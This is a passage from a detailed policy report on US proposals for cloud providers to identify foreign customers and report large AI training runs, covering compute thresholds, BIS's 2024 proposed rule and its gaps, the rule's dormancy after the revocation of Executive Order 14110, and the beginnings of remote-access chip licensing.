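| Qwen3-Max | China | September | 1.5 × 10^25 | 30× | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10× | 145 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3× | 139 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the compute and came out a month earlier. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so two points is roughly two months of progress.

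The comparison is less damning than it looks. The accuracy column is based on Epoch AI's confidence labels, and with a margin of error of a factor of 30, Grok 4 might not have passed 10^26. The Grok models are also poor examples of how much computing improves a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports suspicions that xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements in training methods, and Epoch AI also thinks both models were inefficient for their size. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, used about sixteen times as much computing as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher, equivalent to about four months of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model on the list, scored 154 but has no compute estimate, so it isn't evidence for either side.

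Epoch AI still considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It argues that larger companies can also afford more experiments and better-paid researchers, and can copy published ideas as easily as anyone else. Distillation is the only method it identifies that clearly helps companies with less computing power more than their richer rivals, and it doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap. Consistent with this view, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

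Training compute is a reasonable guide to who will reach a new level of capability first, but a much worse guide to who will have that capability a year later. Biden's test was about the second, because a model that can help hackers can still help them after a more capable one comes out. For example, Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 with less than 10^26 operations, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models, with 57.1 points against 59.9 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.

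A fixed threshold also quickly becomes obsolete as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, what took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, close to the estimates for several of the Chinese models in the table. At the high end, it would take about 5 × 10^20, or two weeks on a single chip. Nobody has come near that for a model with broad abilities, so the higher rate is very unlikely to have held throughout.

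*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Its main evidence is inference scaling, which means giving a trained model more computing power when it answers so that it can reason for longer or try many solutions. A customer can do this without training anything. The paper still accepts training thresholds as a first screen if there are other checks. Barnett also points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of computing power when the model answers, the work may only be feasible on large clusters that governments already monitor.

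The first premise therefore holds for foreign developers only in a weaker form than its advocates needed. A frontier-scale run is still enormous, but a developer a few months behind can use a much less conspicuous one. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, would occupy roughly 3,000 of the chips in the worked example for 90 days. That is not far from the 2,300 chips INF Tech used in Indonesia, which Tan considered far too few to train a new frontier model. The developer would probably rent more in total, since Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of research computing, but much of the rest would look like many smaller jobs.

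Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help only somewhat. It would cover Qwen3-Max, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, but probably not DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, including American models, which a rule about foreign customers would not cover. Officials could probably read that many reports. A threshold low enough to cover V4-Pro would produce many more, and would have to keep falling as training became more efficient.

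## The 2024 proposed rule on identifying customers and reporting runs

BIS published its proposal on 29 January 2024, three months after Biden signed the AI order, and accepted comments until 29 April. The proposal combined the identity checks that Trump had ordered in 2021 with Biden's two additions, checks by foreign resellers and reports of training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text. The Department of Commerce's long explanatory preamble differs from that text on several points. The department expected to give providers about a year after the final rule to comply.

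The identification duties, in sections 7.302 to 7.305, would have applied to every foreign account, including free trials, unless the Secretary of Commerce granted an exemption under section 7.306. The reporting duty, in section 7.308, would have applied only to the training of certain models.

### Who is a foreign customer

The customer is whoever contracts with the provider for the account. A customer is foreign unless it is a US person, meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or "any person located in the United States".

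Nationality therefore does not always determine whether a customer is foreign. A Norwegian student who opens an account while living in Chicago is a US person, and so is an American living in Oslo. BIS did not explain when a company is "located" in the United States. A company from country A with a sales office in California might claim that it is, and the definition does not clearly rule this out. The developer in the invented case has no such office, so it is foreign on any reading.

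An American customer's account falls outside the rule only if all the customer's beneficial owners are also US persons. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A provider has to ask Americans about themselves to apply either test. Under the preamble, providers would collect the same basic data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. The regulatory text requires the full list of data only from foreign customers and owners, but it also requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American. A provider that simply believed such claims would be breaking the rule, which largely supports the point ITIF made in 2021. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and other internet businesses, concluded that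 a cautious provider would end up verifying everyone.

### Hard cases of ownership

Suppose a foreign group sets up a wholly owned company in Delaware and has it rent the chips. The Delaware company is a US person, so it is not a foreign customer. Its foreign parent cannot be a beneficial owner, because only individuals can be. The provider therefore has to look for the individuals behind the parent. If a foreign founder holds 40 percent of the parent, that founder indirectly owns 40 percent of the subsidiary, and the provider must identify and verify the founder much as it would a foreign customer.

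If no individual holds 25 percent of the parent, the result depends on whether a foreign individual has "substantial control" over the subsidiary. BIS did not define this phrase and asked for comments on its meaning. The parent's chief executive is an obvious candidate, since he or she can usually replace the subsidiary's managers. But a provider might consider only the subsidiary's own American president. It would then conclude that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, and the account would be exempt from the whole rule, including the reporting duty.

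The proposed rule's text partly answers this. The exclusion covers accounts "opened for use by that U.S. person", and the reporting duty covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". If the subsidiary trains a model for its parent, the account is arguably not for its own use, and the provider would have to report a covered run once it knew about the arrangement. This argument is much weaker if the subsidiary trains a model for itself and later shares the weights with its parent.

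A listed company formed in country A is a foreign customer whoever owns its shares, so the provider must identify it. The ownership test affects only which individuals the provider records. If the largest shareholder has 9 percent, below the 25 percent threshold, the provider must look at who controls the company instead, and would probably record the chief executive or a founder whose shares carry extra votes.

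A government's stake is harder to record. If a ministry in country A owned 60 percent of the developer, the ministry would not be a beneficial owner, because it is not an individual. The provider would record whichever official or manager it thought was in control. Someone reading the file would see a person's name and might miss that the state owned most of the developer.

Four foreign investors could each own 24 percent of a US company and an American the remaining 4 percent. The company would be 96 percent foreign-owned, but it would have no foreign beneficial owner under the ownership test because each foreign stake is just below the threshold. Chains of companies cause a similar problem. If a foreigner owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer, multiplying the stakes gives 24 percent. But a majority owner can normally direct how the holding company uses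 its whole 40 percent stake, which would satisfy the words "owns or controls". BIS did not say how to calculate indirect stakes. *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership* (Friedman 2024) reports that the software trade group BSA wanted the rule to focus more on foreign ownership.

These gaps matter more for AI training than for hacking, because a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing could set up a Delaware company with four carefully chosen shareholders for a tiny fraction of that cost. A hacker who wants a server for an afternoon will not usually go to that trouble.

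### What the provider collects and checks

Each provider would write its own Customer Identification Program (CIP), suited to its size, products and risks. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a law firm's summary, notes that this closely resembles the programme banks must run. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect nearly the same details that the 2021 order listed. BIS added the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners. It dropped national identification numbers because it had come to see checking them as unnecessary and too burdensome. The provider would not have to ask what the computing was for or how much the customer intended to use, both central to Egan and Heim's proposal.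 The file on the developer in country A would contain the founders' names and the engineers' IP addresses but might not mention AI.

BIS let the provider choose which documents, other methods, or both to use to verify this information, as long as it reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The CIP also had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account because the checks had failed, and how a legitimate customer could get a mistake corrected.

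The proposed rule is inconsistent on timing. It requires procedures for verifying a customer before opening an account, but also terms for using an account while verification is still under way. BIS asked commenters whether to allow such early access. It would be a convenience for someone renting a single server, but a developer with ten thousand chips could complete a good part of a 90-day run before the provider finished tracing its ownership.

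Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years for banks. BIS chose the period to give investigators time to request the records if they suspected hacking. Two years is rather short for AI training, because a developer can keep using a model, or pass it to others, long after closing the account used to train it. If officials became worried about a model three years later, the provider might already have deleted the records.

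### What Commerce would learn from the identification rules

Once a year, each provider would send the Commerce Department a certification describing its CIP and its business. The certification would include the number of customers, the customer base in foreign countries and a list of all foreign resellers. The provider would also have to report how many accounts belonged to foreign customers whose identity it had not verified, when it opened those accounts and when it would close them if the checks kept failing. Finally, it would have to describe how it detected hacking and large training runs.

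The certification would not include customers' names. Commerce could request a copy of the CIP within ten days, point out shortcomings, or request an audit of how the provider ran it. But the customer files would stay with the provider, and their stated purpose was to help with law enforcement requests. If the run in the invented case fell below the reporting threshold, the provider would include the developer in its customer count without naming it.

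### Resellers

American resellers would have the same duties as other US providers, though they could adopt their supplier's CIP by agreement. US providers would have to ensure that each of their foreign resellers had a CIP meeting nearly the same standard. In the invented case, the reseller in country C would have to collect and verify the details of the developer in country A.

Those details would stay in country C. The US provider would receive the reseller's written procedures and the information needed for the annual certification, but would have no duty to obtain the names of the reseller's customers. The provider, and through it the Department of Commerce, would learn those names only from a report of a covered training run. The rule would still have helped investigators, because a reseller that keeps proper records can hand them over. In the rule's preamble, the department complained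 that some foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities at all.

If evidence showed that a reseller had no working customer identification program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The same deadline would apply if continuing the relationship increased the risk of malicious use.

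A second reseller in the chain makes this harder. Suppose the reseller in country C rents capacity to a reseller in country D, which rents it to the developer. The firm in country D fits the definition of a foreign reseller, and the duties cover any reseller that the US provider contracts with, enables "or otherwise" allows to resell. But the provider has no contract with that firm and may not know it exists. The provider's contract with the first reseller could forbid renting to other resellers, but the provider would depend on the first reseller to obey.

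### Exemptions and special measures

A provider could be exempted from the identification rules by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, under which it would look for warning signs of hacking, investigate them, and suspend accounts where necessary. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke an exemption at any time. Cooperation with law enforcement and membership of a group that shared threat data would count in the provider's favour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) favoured this route over identity checks but called for minimum standards, and for due process before a revocation.

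An exempt provider would still have to report training runs. The report would have to name the foreign customer's beneficial owners, but the provider might never have asked who they were, a problem BIS did not address. The provider would have to find out within the reporting deadline or collect the information from every customer that might train a large model, which would reduce the exemption's benefit.

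Section 7.307 set out how the Secretary would use the 2021 order's power to bar or restrict foreign persons, or everyone in a country, in response to hacking. Each measure would last up to a year and could be extended.

This power was poorly suited to stopping a training run. It required past or present hacking, so it would not cover a developer that had never hacked anyone, however dangerous its model. It was also slow. Under the regulatory text, providers would have at least 180 days before they had to act, so a customer in the middle of a 90-day run could finish it and copy the weights. In the preamble, however, measures take effect 30 days after publication. Commerce could instead review the transaction under its existing powers over information technology supply chains, which let it prohibit certain deals.

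### Which models the reporting duty covered

A provider would have had to report a training run only if the model was large and had "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". BIS took this test from Biden's order. Under its definition, a model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it had to have capabilities that could help with or automate some aspect of malicious cyber activity.

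A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many kinds of task. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. BIS gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards against misuse.

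The part of the definition about malicious activity excludes very little, because BIS included social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and the spread of disinformation. Any model that writes fluent emails could help with both. The part about technical conditions also excludes little, because the phrase "technical parameters of concern" doesn't specify any parameters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's summary, warned that without narrow parameters the definition could include any sufficiently large model.

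BIS planned to set the parameters later, in interpretive rules that it would publish in the Federal Register and update as technology changed. It mentioned one possible condition, a threshold for the computing used in pre-training, the first main stage of training. Such a threshold would not count later reinforcement learning. The customer in the earlier example, with 6 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, would stay below a limit of 10^26 even if one provider supplied the chips for both.

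BIS does not appear to have issued any of these interpretive rules, and the regulation they would have interpreted never became final. If it had become final before the technical conditions were ready, providers might have used the order's interim test of 10^26 operations, although the proposed text does not mention that test. The text also says that a model counts if it meets the published conditions, but not that only such models count, so a provider could not be sure that a model outside them was exempt. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected to the procedure. Agencies can issue interpretive rules without asking for comments, but BIS intended these rules to be binding and to determine who had to report.

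### When a provider "knows" about a run

A provider would have to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it. The proposal took its definition of this word from the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations. Knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards facts they know or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

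Suppose a foreign company known for its language models reserves 100,000 chips on one network for two months. The provider is likely aware of a high probability that the company will train a large model, even if this is not written in the contract. If the provider has told its sales staff never to ask such customers about their plans, that instruction is evidence of wilful avoidance.

A merely careless provider is a harder case. If a customer announces its training run in a press release and nobody at the provider reads it, the provider probably lacks knowledge under the definition, because it has neither disregarded a fact it knew nor tried to avoid knowing. But the preamble describes it as a violation to leave out a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about, and a diligent provider should perhaps have read the press release. The regulatory text would normally prevail over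 the preamble, but a provider's lawyers would not want to rely on that.

The proposal did not expressly require providers to monitor customers' work. But the annual certification had to describe the provider's procedures and tools for identifying large training runs, so BIS evidently expected providers to have some. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that providers could not see what customers were running and should be allowed to rely on what customers told them.

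The standard is stricter than it first appears because a covered transaction includes any transaction for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. A provider knows how many chips it is renting out and for how long, so it can calculate whether they could perform a given number of operations. Under a literal reading, the provider would have to report every large enough foreign rental, even one used only to answer users' questions with finished models. But in all of BIS's examples, the parties have agreed on training or have some reason to expect it, which suggests a narrower reading.

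### The four examples

BIS illustrated the reporting duty with four cases. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions, so the provider must file a report.

In the second example, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud. The investment is a covered transaction because the US company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. BIS defined "transaction" as any transfer of value, including investments, so the parties cannot avoid a report by structuring a rental as a purchase of shares.

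Whether the investor must report depends on what it believes the foreign company will do with the credits. If the company plans to use them only to run finished models, the investor has nothing to report at first, unless the words "could result" are read literally. If the company then changes its plans, the transaction becomes covered, and the deadline should run from the day the investor has reason to believe the plans have changed. The credits may also pay for only half of a training run, with the rest done on another company's cloud. BIS included no method for adding up computing across providers, and neither provider would necessarily know about the other's half.

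**Training on a client's behalf.** In the third and fourth examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client. In the fourth, the machines are in someone else's building, and the company doing the training must file the report. This prevents a foreign developer from avoiding a report by hiring a US company to do the training. But the examples do not fit the rest of the rule very well, because the reporting duty falls on IaaS providers. A consultancy that trains models on its own machines does not let its clients run their own software, so it may not be an IaaS provider.

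In the third example, the planned model does not initially meet the technical conditions. After training begins, adjustments to the procedure or "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the company reason to believe that the finished model will meet them, and the proposed rule then covers the transaction.

For an ordinary rental, suppose the interpretive rules had set a simple threshold of 10^26 operations. A foreign developer rents 20,000 of the chips from the earlier example for 90 days. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform:

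20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 × 10^23 operations per day

In 90 days the total is about 6.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. On day 80, the developer extends the contract by 60 days, so the run will now pass 10^26 on day 145 and end on day 150. The extension is a change in the arrangements that could result in a covered model, so the provider should report by day 95, with 55 days of training left. If the provider instead relies only on its usage figures and notices the crossing on day 145, the report is due on day 160, ten days after the run has ended. Egan and Heim's early warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would have helped, but BIS did not propose them.

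In a comment for the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) proposed counting only computing used within a limited period, such as three months, to exclude customers who slowly accumulate operations for purposes other than training. With a three-month window, nobody would have to report the run in this example, since it uses at most 6.2 × 10^25 operations in any 90 days. Voci also wanted to exclude fine-tuning, which the proposed rule's broad definition of training includes.

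### Deadlines and contents of a report

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A US provider has a covered transaction with a foreign customer | Provider reports to Commerce | 15 days after the transaction or after gaining knowledge of it |
| A foreign reseller has a covered transaction | Reseller reports to the US provider | 15 days after the transaction or after gaining knowledge of it |
| The provider has a reseller's report | Provider forwards it to Commerce | 30 days after the transaction |
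| Commerce asks for more information | Provider answers | 15 days after the request |
| The provider learns of an error in its report | Provider corrects it | 15 days after learning of it |

All of these are calendar days. Suppose the developer in country A signs a contract for a covered run on 1 March and begins 90 days of training two weeks later. Commerce would receive the provider's report by 16 March. If the developer went through the reseller in country C, Commerce would receive it by 31 March, with more than ten weeks of training left. The proposed deadlines were therefore nearly early enough for the early intervention that Egan and Heim argue for. But the proposal did not require anyone to wait for Commerce's approval, so the customer could start training before the report arrived.

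The deadline for forwarding a reseller's report can be impossible to meet. If the reseller first learns on day 40 that its customer is training a covered model, it has until day 55 to tell the US provider, but the provider's deadline for forwarding the report was day 30.

Biden's order required only the customer's identity and the existence of the run, and the preamble describes the report in much the same way. The regulatory text asks for considerably more. Besides the customer's identifying information, a report had to contain:

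- the estimated number of operations in the run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including, as far as one can tell from a garbled sentence, the type of chip;
- the policies for protecting the model's weights against theft;
- any security incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

Officials would have learned from the report who was training the model, how large the run was and when it would finish. They could also have used the chip type and dates to check roughly whether the stated number of operations was plausible. The provider would have had to certify that the report was true and complete, though it would have known much of this information only from the customer. Voci objected that providers had no direct access to customers' training and security practices.

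The report had to state where the customer was and where the training request came from but, surprisingly, not where the data centre was. In the invented case, Commerce would learn from the first report about the developer in country A, but might not learn that the training was taking place in country B. Commerce could ask for the location in a follow-up request, which the text allows for activities or risks that concern national security.

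### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The fixed amount would apply to small accounts and is large compared with the price of a server, but the maximum would be far higher for large training runs. Heim and Egan put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $350 million or more, so a provider that failed to report one could in theory face a penalty of $700 million. A wilful violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

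US officials would find it hard to collect such a penalty from a reseller in country C with no American assets, so the more practical threat was the loss of its supply. If a provider had evidence that a foreign reseller was not reporting covered runs, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that the reseller had done neither, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. BIS set no deadline for this suspension, unlike the 30 days for a reseller that failed to fix its identity checks, so a slow exchange of letters could easily last as long as the training run.

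## What became of the order and the proposed rule

No cloud provider had to report a training run, because Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had finalised its rule. But the 2021 order on customer identification is still in force, and BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Nothing |
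| Executive Order 13984 | In force | Require customer identification |
| January 2024 proposal for cloud providers | Never final, no withdrawal on record | Finalise the identification part; training reports would probably need a new presidential order |
| September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners | Never final | Act only under the Defense Production Act itself |
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Nothing (state bill) |

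### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term through Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register (2025) published eight days later. Trump's order is mainly a list of the Biden orders he was cancelling. The copy kept by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, also lists orders on educational equity, tribal colleges and infrastructure spending. Trump gave no reason specific to AI.

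The revocation ended the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require training reports under subsection (c), and the emergency powers that Biden had delegated for that purpose under subsection (e). It also ended the interim test of 10^26 operations. BIS therefore lost the authority on which it had based the reporting part of its proposal.

The outcome might have been more complicated if BIS had finished the rule in 2024, since regulations generally remain in effect until an agency repeals them. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls on advanced chips, took effect a week before Trump's inauguration, according to GAO. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but its formal repeal was still on the department's list of planned actions for 2026.

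### What Executive Order 13984 still allows

The 2021 order depends on the national emergency over hacking, which a president must renew every year. Trump renewed it in March 2025 and again in March 2026. The second notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), extends the emergency for one year beyond 1 April 2026. It cites both the 2021 order and Biden's, and marks only Biden's as revoked.

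Commerce could therefore still require customer identification without the training report, but it is under little pressure to do so. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, set a deadline for proposing the regulations but not for making them final. Commerce issued the proposal in 2024, more than two years late.

Checks by resellers could probably remain too, even though Biden's instruction on them is no longer in force, because the 2021 order covers the identity of any foreign person who is a "lessee or sub-lessee" of US cloud services. In the hypothetical case, the developer in country A is a sub-lessee when it rents through the reseller in country C.

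Training reports are harder to fit under the 2021 order. A lawyer for Commerce could argue that the order sets only minimum requirements and that a model useful to hackers falls within its purpose. But Trump described that purpose as keeping records and deterring hackers, and Biden evidently thought that reports on AI training needed a new instruction. The underlying statute has not changed, so a president could restore that instruction with a short order.

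Because the rule is unfinished, the Secretary also cannot yet use the 2021 order's power to make providers bar or restrict foreign customers over hacking. The order allows such measures only from 180 days after the identification rules become final. If BIS finalised them on 1 January 2027, the earliest date for a measure would be 30 June 2027.

A revived rule would tell officials little about training, because providers would keep the customer files and send Commerce no names.

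### The proposal in the regulatory agendas

Twice a year, US agencies normally publish the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules they are working on. Each rule has an identifying number. The customer identification rule was 0605-AA61 in 2021, when the Secretary's office was responsible for it, and became 0694-AJ35 under BIS. Its public docket is DOC-2021-0007. These numbers help distinguish it from several other rules on similar subjects.

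Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* (2024), a law firm's summary of the agenda published in July 2024, describes a rule BIS was planning on cloud and data centre services from companies under the control of a foreign adversary. That rule would deal with the risks of using, for example, a Chinese cloud. The summary does not mention the customer identification rule, which deals with foreigners who use American clouds.

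In February 2025, Commerce asked the Federal Register not to print the department's latest agenda (Federal Register, 2025), but this did not affect the rules listed in it. The next edition was for spring 2025. A table by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) shows no other edition before a single one for 2026, which Commerce announced in the Federal Register in August 2026.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized both editions in *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* and *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. Neither summary mentions the customer identification rule, whether as pending, completed or withdrawn. This is weak evidence, because the summaries cover only rules that affect international trade and may have left it out for that reason. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory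 Priorities* for 2026 names three important BIS rules, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones.

A final cloud rule is very unlikely to appear soon. White House officials must review significant rules before publication, and their list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had 187 entries on 4 December 2026. The only one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concerned equipment for separating lithium isotopes.

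These records contain no formal withdrawal, and AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025. The proposal is best described as dormant. It has no expiry date, and BIS could still finalise the identification part after responding to the 2024 comments, though it might want to ask for new ones given how much the cloud market has changed since then.

BIS withdrew a different draft rule in March 2026, two weeks after sending it for White House review. The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) identifies it as the planned replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule.

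### The proposal for American developers and cluster owners

In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed requiring regular reports from the two groups that Biden's order had covered under the Defense Production Act, developers of large models and owners of large computing clusters. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model above the order's threshold, acquiring a cluster above its capacity threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions on topics such as safety tests and the protection of model weights.

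The duty covered US persons, including the foreign branches of American companies, so an American cloud company might have had to report a large cluster abroad. But the report would have described the cluster and not its customers. By itself, it would have shown only that a country had a large American data centre, which is usually public knowledge. Officials could have combined it with reports under the cloud rule to learn both where the largest clusters were and which foreign developers were training on them.

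BIS never finalised this proposal. Its legal position differs from that of the cloud reporting duty because the power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act and did not depend on Biden's order. When Trump revoked that order, he removed the instruction to demand these particular reports.

### California's cluster provision

California's legislature passed a similar duty for cloud providers in August 2024, as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. It would have applied whenever a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator of the cluster would have had to:

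- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the records, including the IP addresses used, for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any computing the customer was using to train or run models.

California's bill was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than the federal proposal was. It covered American as well as foreign customers, exempted small accounts, and required operators to ask what the computing was for and to have a working way to stop a training run. But operators would have had to report only when the attorney general asked, so the state would have needed some other reason to look into a customer. It is also doubtful that California could have enforced these duties for a data centre in country B.

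Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not discuss the cluster provision. The law on frontier models that he signed a year later places duties on developers and has no similar provision for cloud providers.

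### Reasons for the change of course

BIS does not seem to have explained why it left the cloud proposal unfinished, so its reasons can only be inferred from statements about related measures. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered agencies to review everything done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The White House said that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened American technological leadership. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance research, BIS similarly said in May 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS also thought that rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries.

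The objection about burdens applies much more to the identification rules than to the training reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS had defined infrastructure as a service so vaguely that it could include almost any internet service that lets users enter information. It also argued that BIS had little evidence the rule would work. Identity checks would have applied to every foreign account, whereas reports on very large training runs would have been rare and would not have prevented anyone from training a model. Trump therefore revoked the authority for the training reports, which were probably the cheaper part of the rule, and kept the authority he had created himself for the identity checks.

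Supporters of the rule could answer that other industries already performed such checks, as the Bureau of Industry and Security argued when it published the proposal. They could also say that the government gave up a source of information just before it needed one. The government began licensing remote access in November 2026 without having collected any reports, although Egan and Heim had recommended that reporting come first.

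The government has probably lost little in practice so far, because no foreign model is publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. But it did lose a reporting system whose threshold BIS could have lowered through its interpretive rules as training became more efficient.

### What a provider must report today

A US provider has no general duty to tell the government about a foreign customer's training run, however large. Suppose country A is not subject to US restrictions, and the developer there rents 100,000 chips, enough to pass 10^26 operations in a month. The provider can sign the contract, supply the chips and close the account without telling any official, though it must still answer a subpoena or other legal demand.

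BIS would, however, learn who the customer was if the provider applied for a licence to serve it, as providers must now do for Chinese and some other remote users. According to Kharon, BIS had already warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for companies headquartered in China might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But a provider that turns such a customer away files no application, and the customer can try another provider.

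Another BIS rule, from January 2025, also uses the phrase "know your customer." According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), that rule introduced a vetting form for the supply chain that manufactures advanced chips. It does not cover customers who rent computing power.

The voluntary framework for frontier models does not fill the gap either. The framework, which Trump called for in a June 2026 executive order, gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. It is aimed at developers whose models are almost ready for release,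 whereas a cloud provider's report could reach officials before training had begun. A foreign developer that trains abroad and never offers its model in the United States would also have little reason to take part.

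## Licensing remote access to chips abroad

US export law long required companies to get permission to send a controlled chip to China, but not to let someone in China use the same chip over a network. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence when data centres abroad serve large Chinese customers, but some other remote access still does not need one.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

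The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply to goods, software and technology. In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether they also applied to selling computing capacity over a network. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider was not the exporter of the results either, since the customer gets the main benefit of sending them abroad. By this reasoning, a provider exports nothing when a foreign customer trains a model on its machines and copies the weights home. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

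A provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals along with remote access would still be exporting those items. Americans also still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries.

The company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running. Its system also used whichever machines were free, so nobody could tell which computer a given customer had used. For that reason, BIS exempted such systems from a rule that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using certain exported computers. In the invented case, however, the developer has reserved an AI cluster, and the provider knows exactly which ten thousand chips are in it.

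The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends and receives data, but the program stays on the server. BIS therefore saw no export of software and no need for a licence, even if the user was a foreign government. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly. It adds that BIS wrote each opinion for a specific set of facts and never meant the opinions to be a complete set of rules for the cloud.

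### The May 2025 guidance

BIS first narrowed its position without changing any regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which BIS called an update to its earlier opinions, concerned AI training for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS named three activities that might need a licence:

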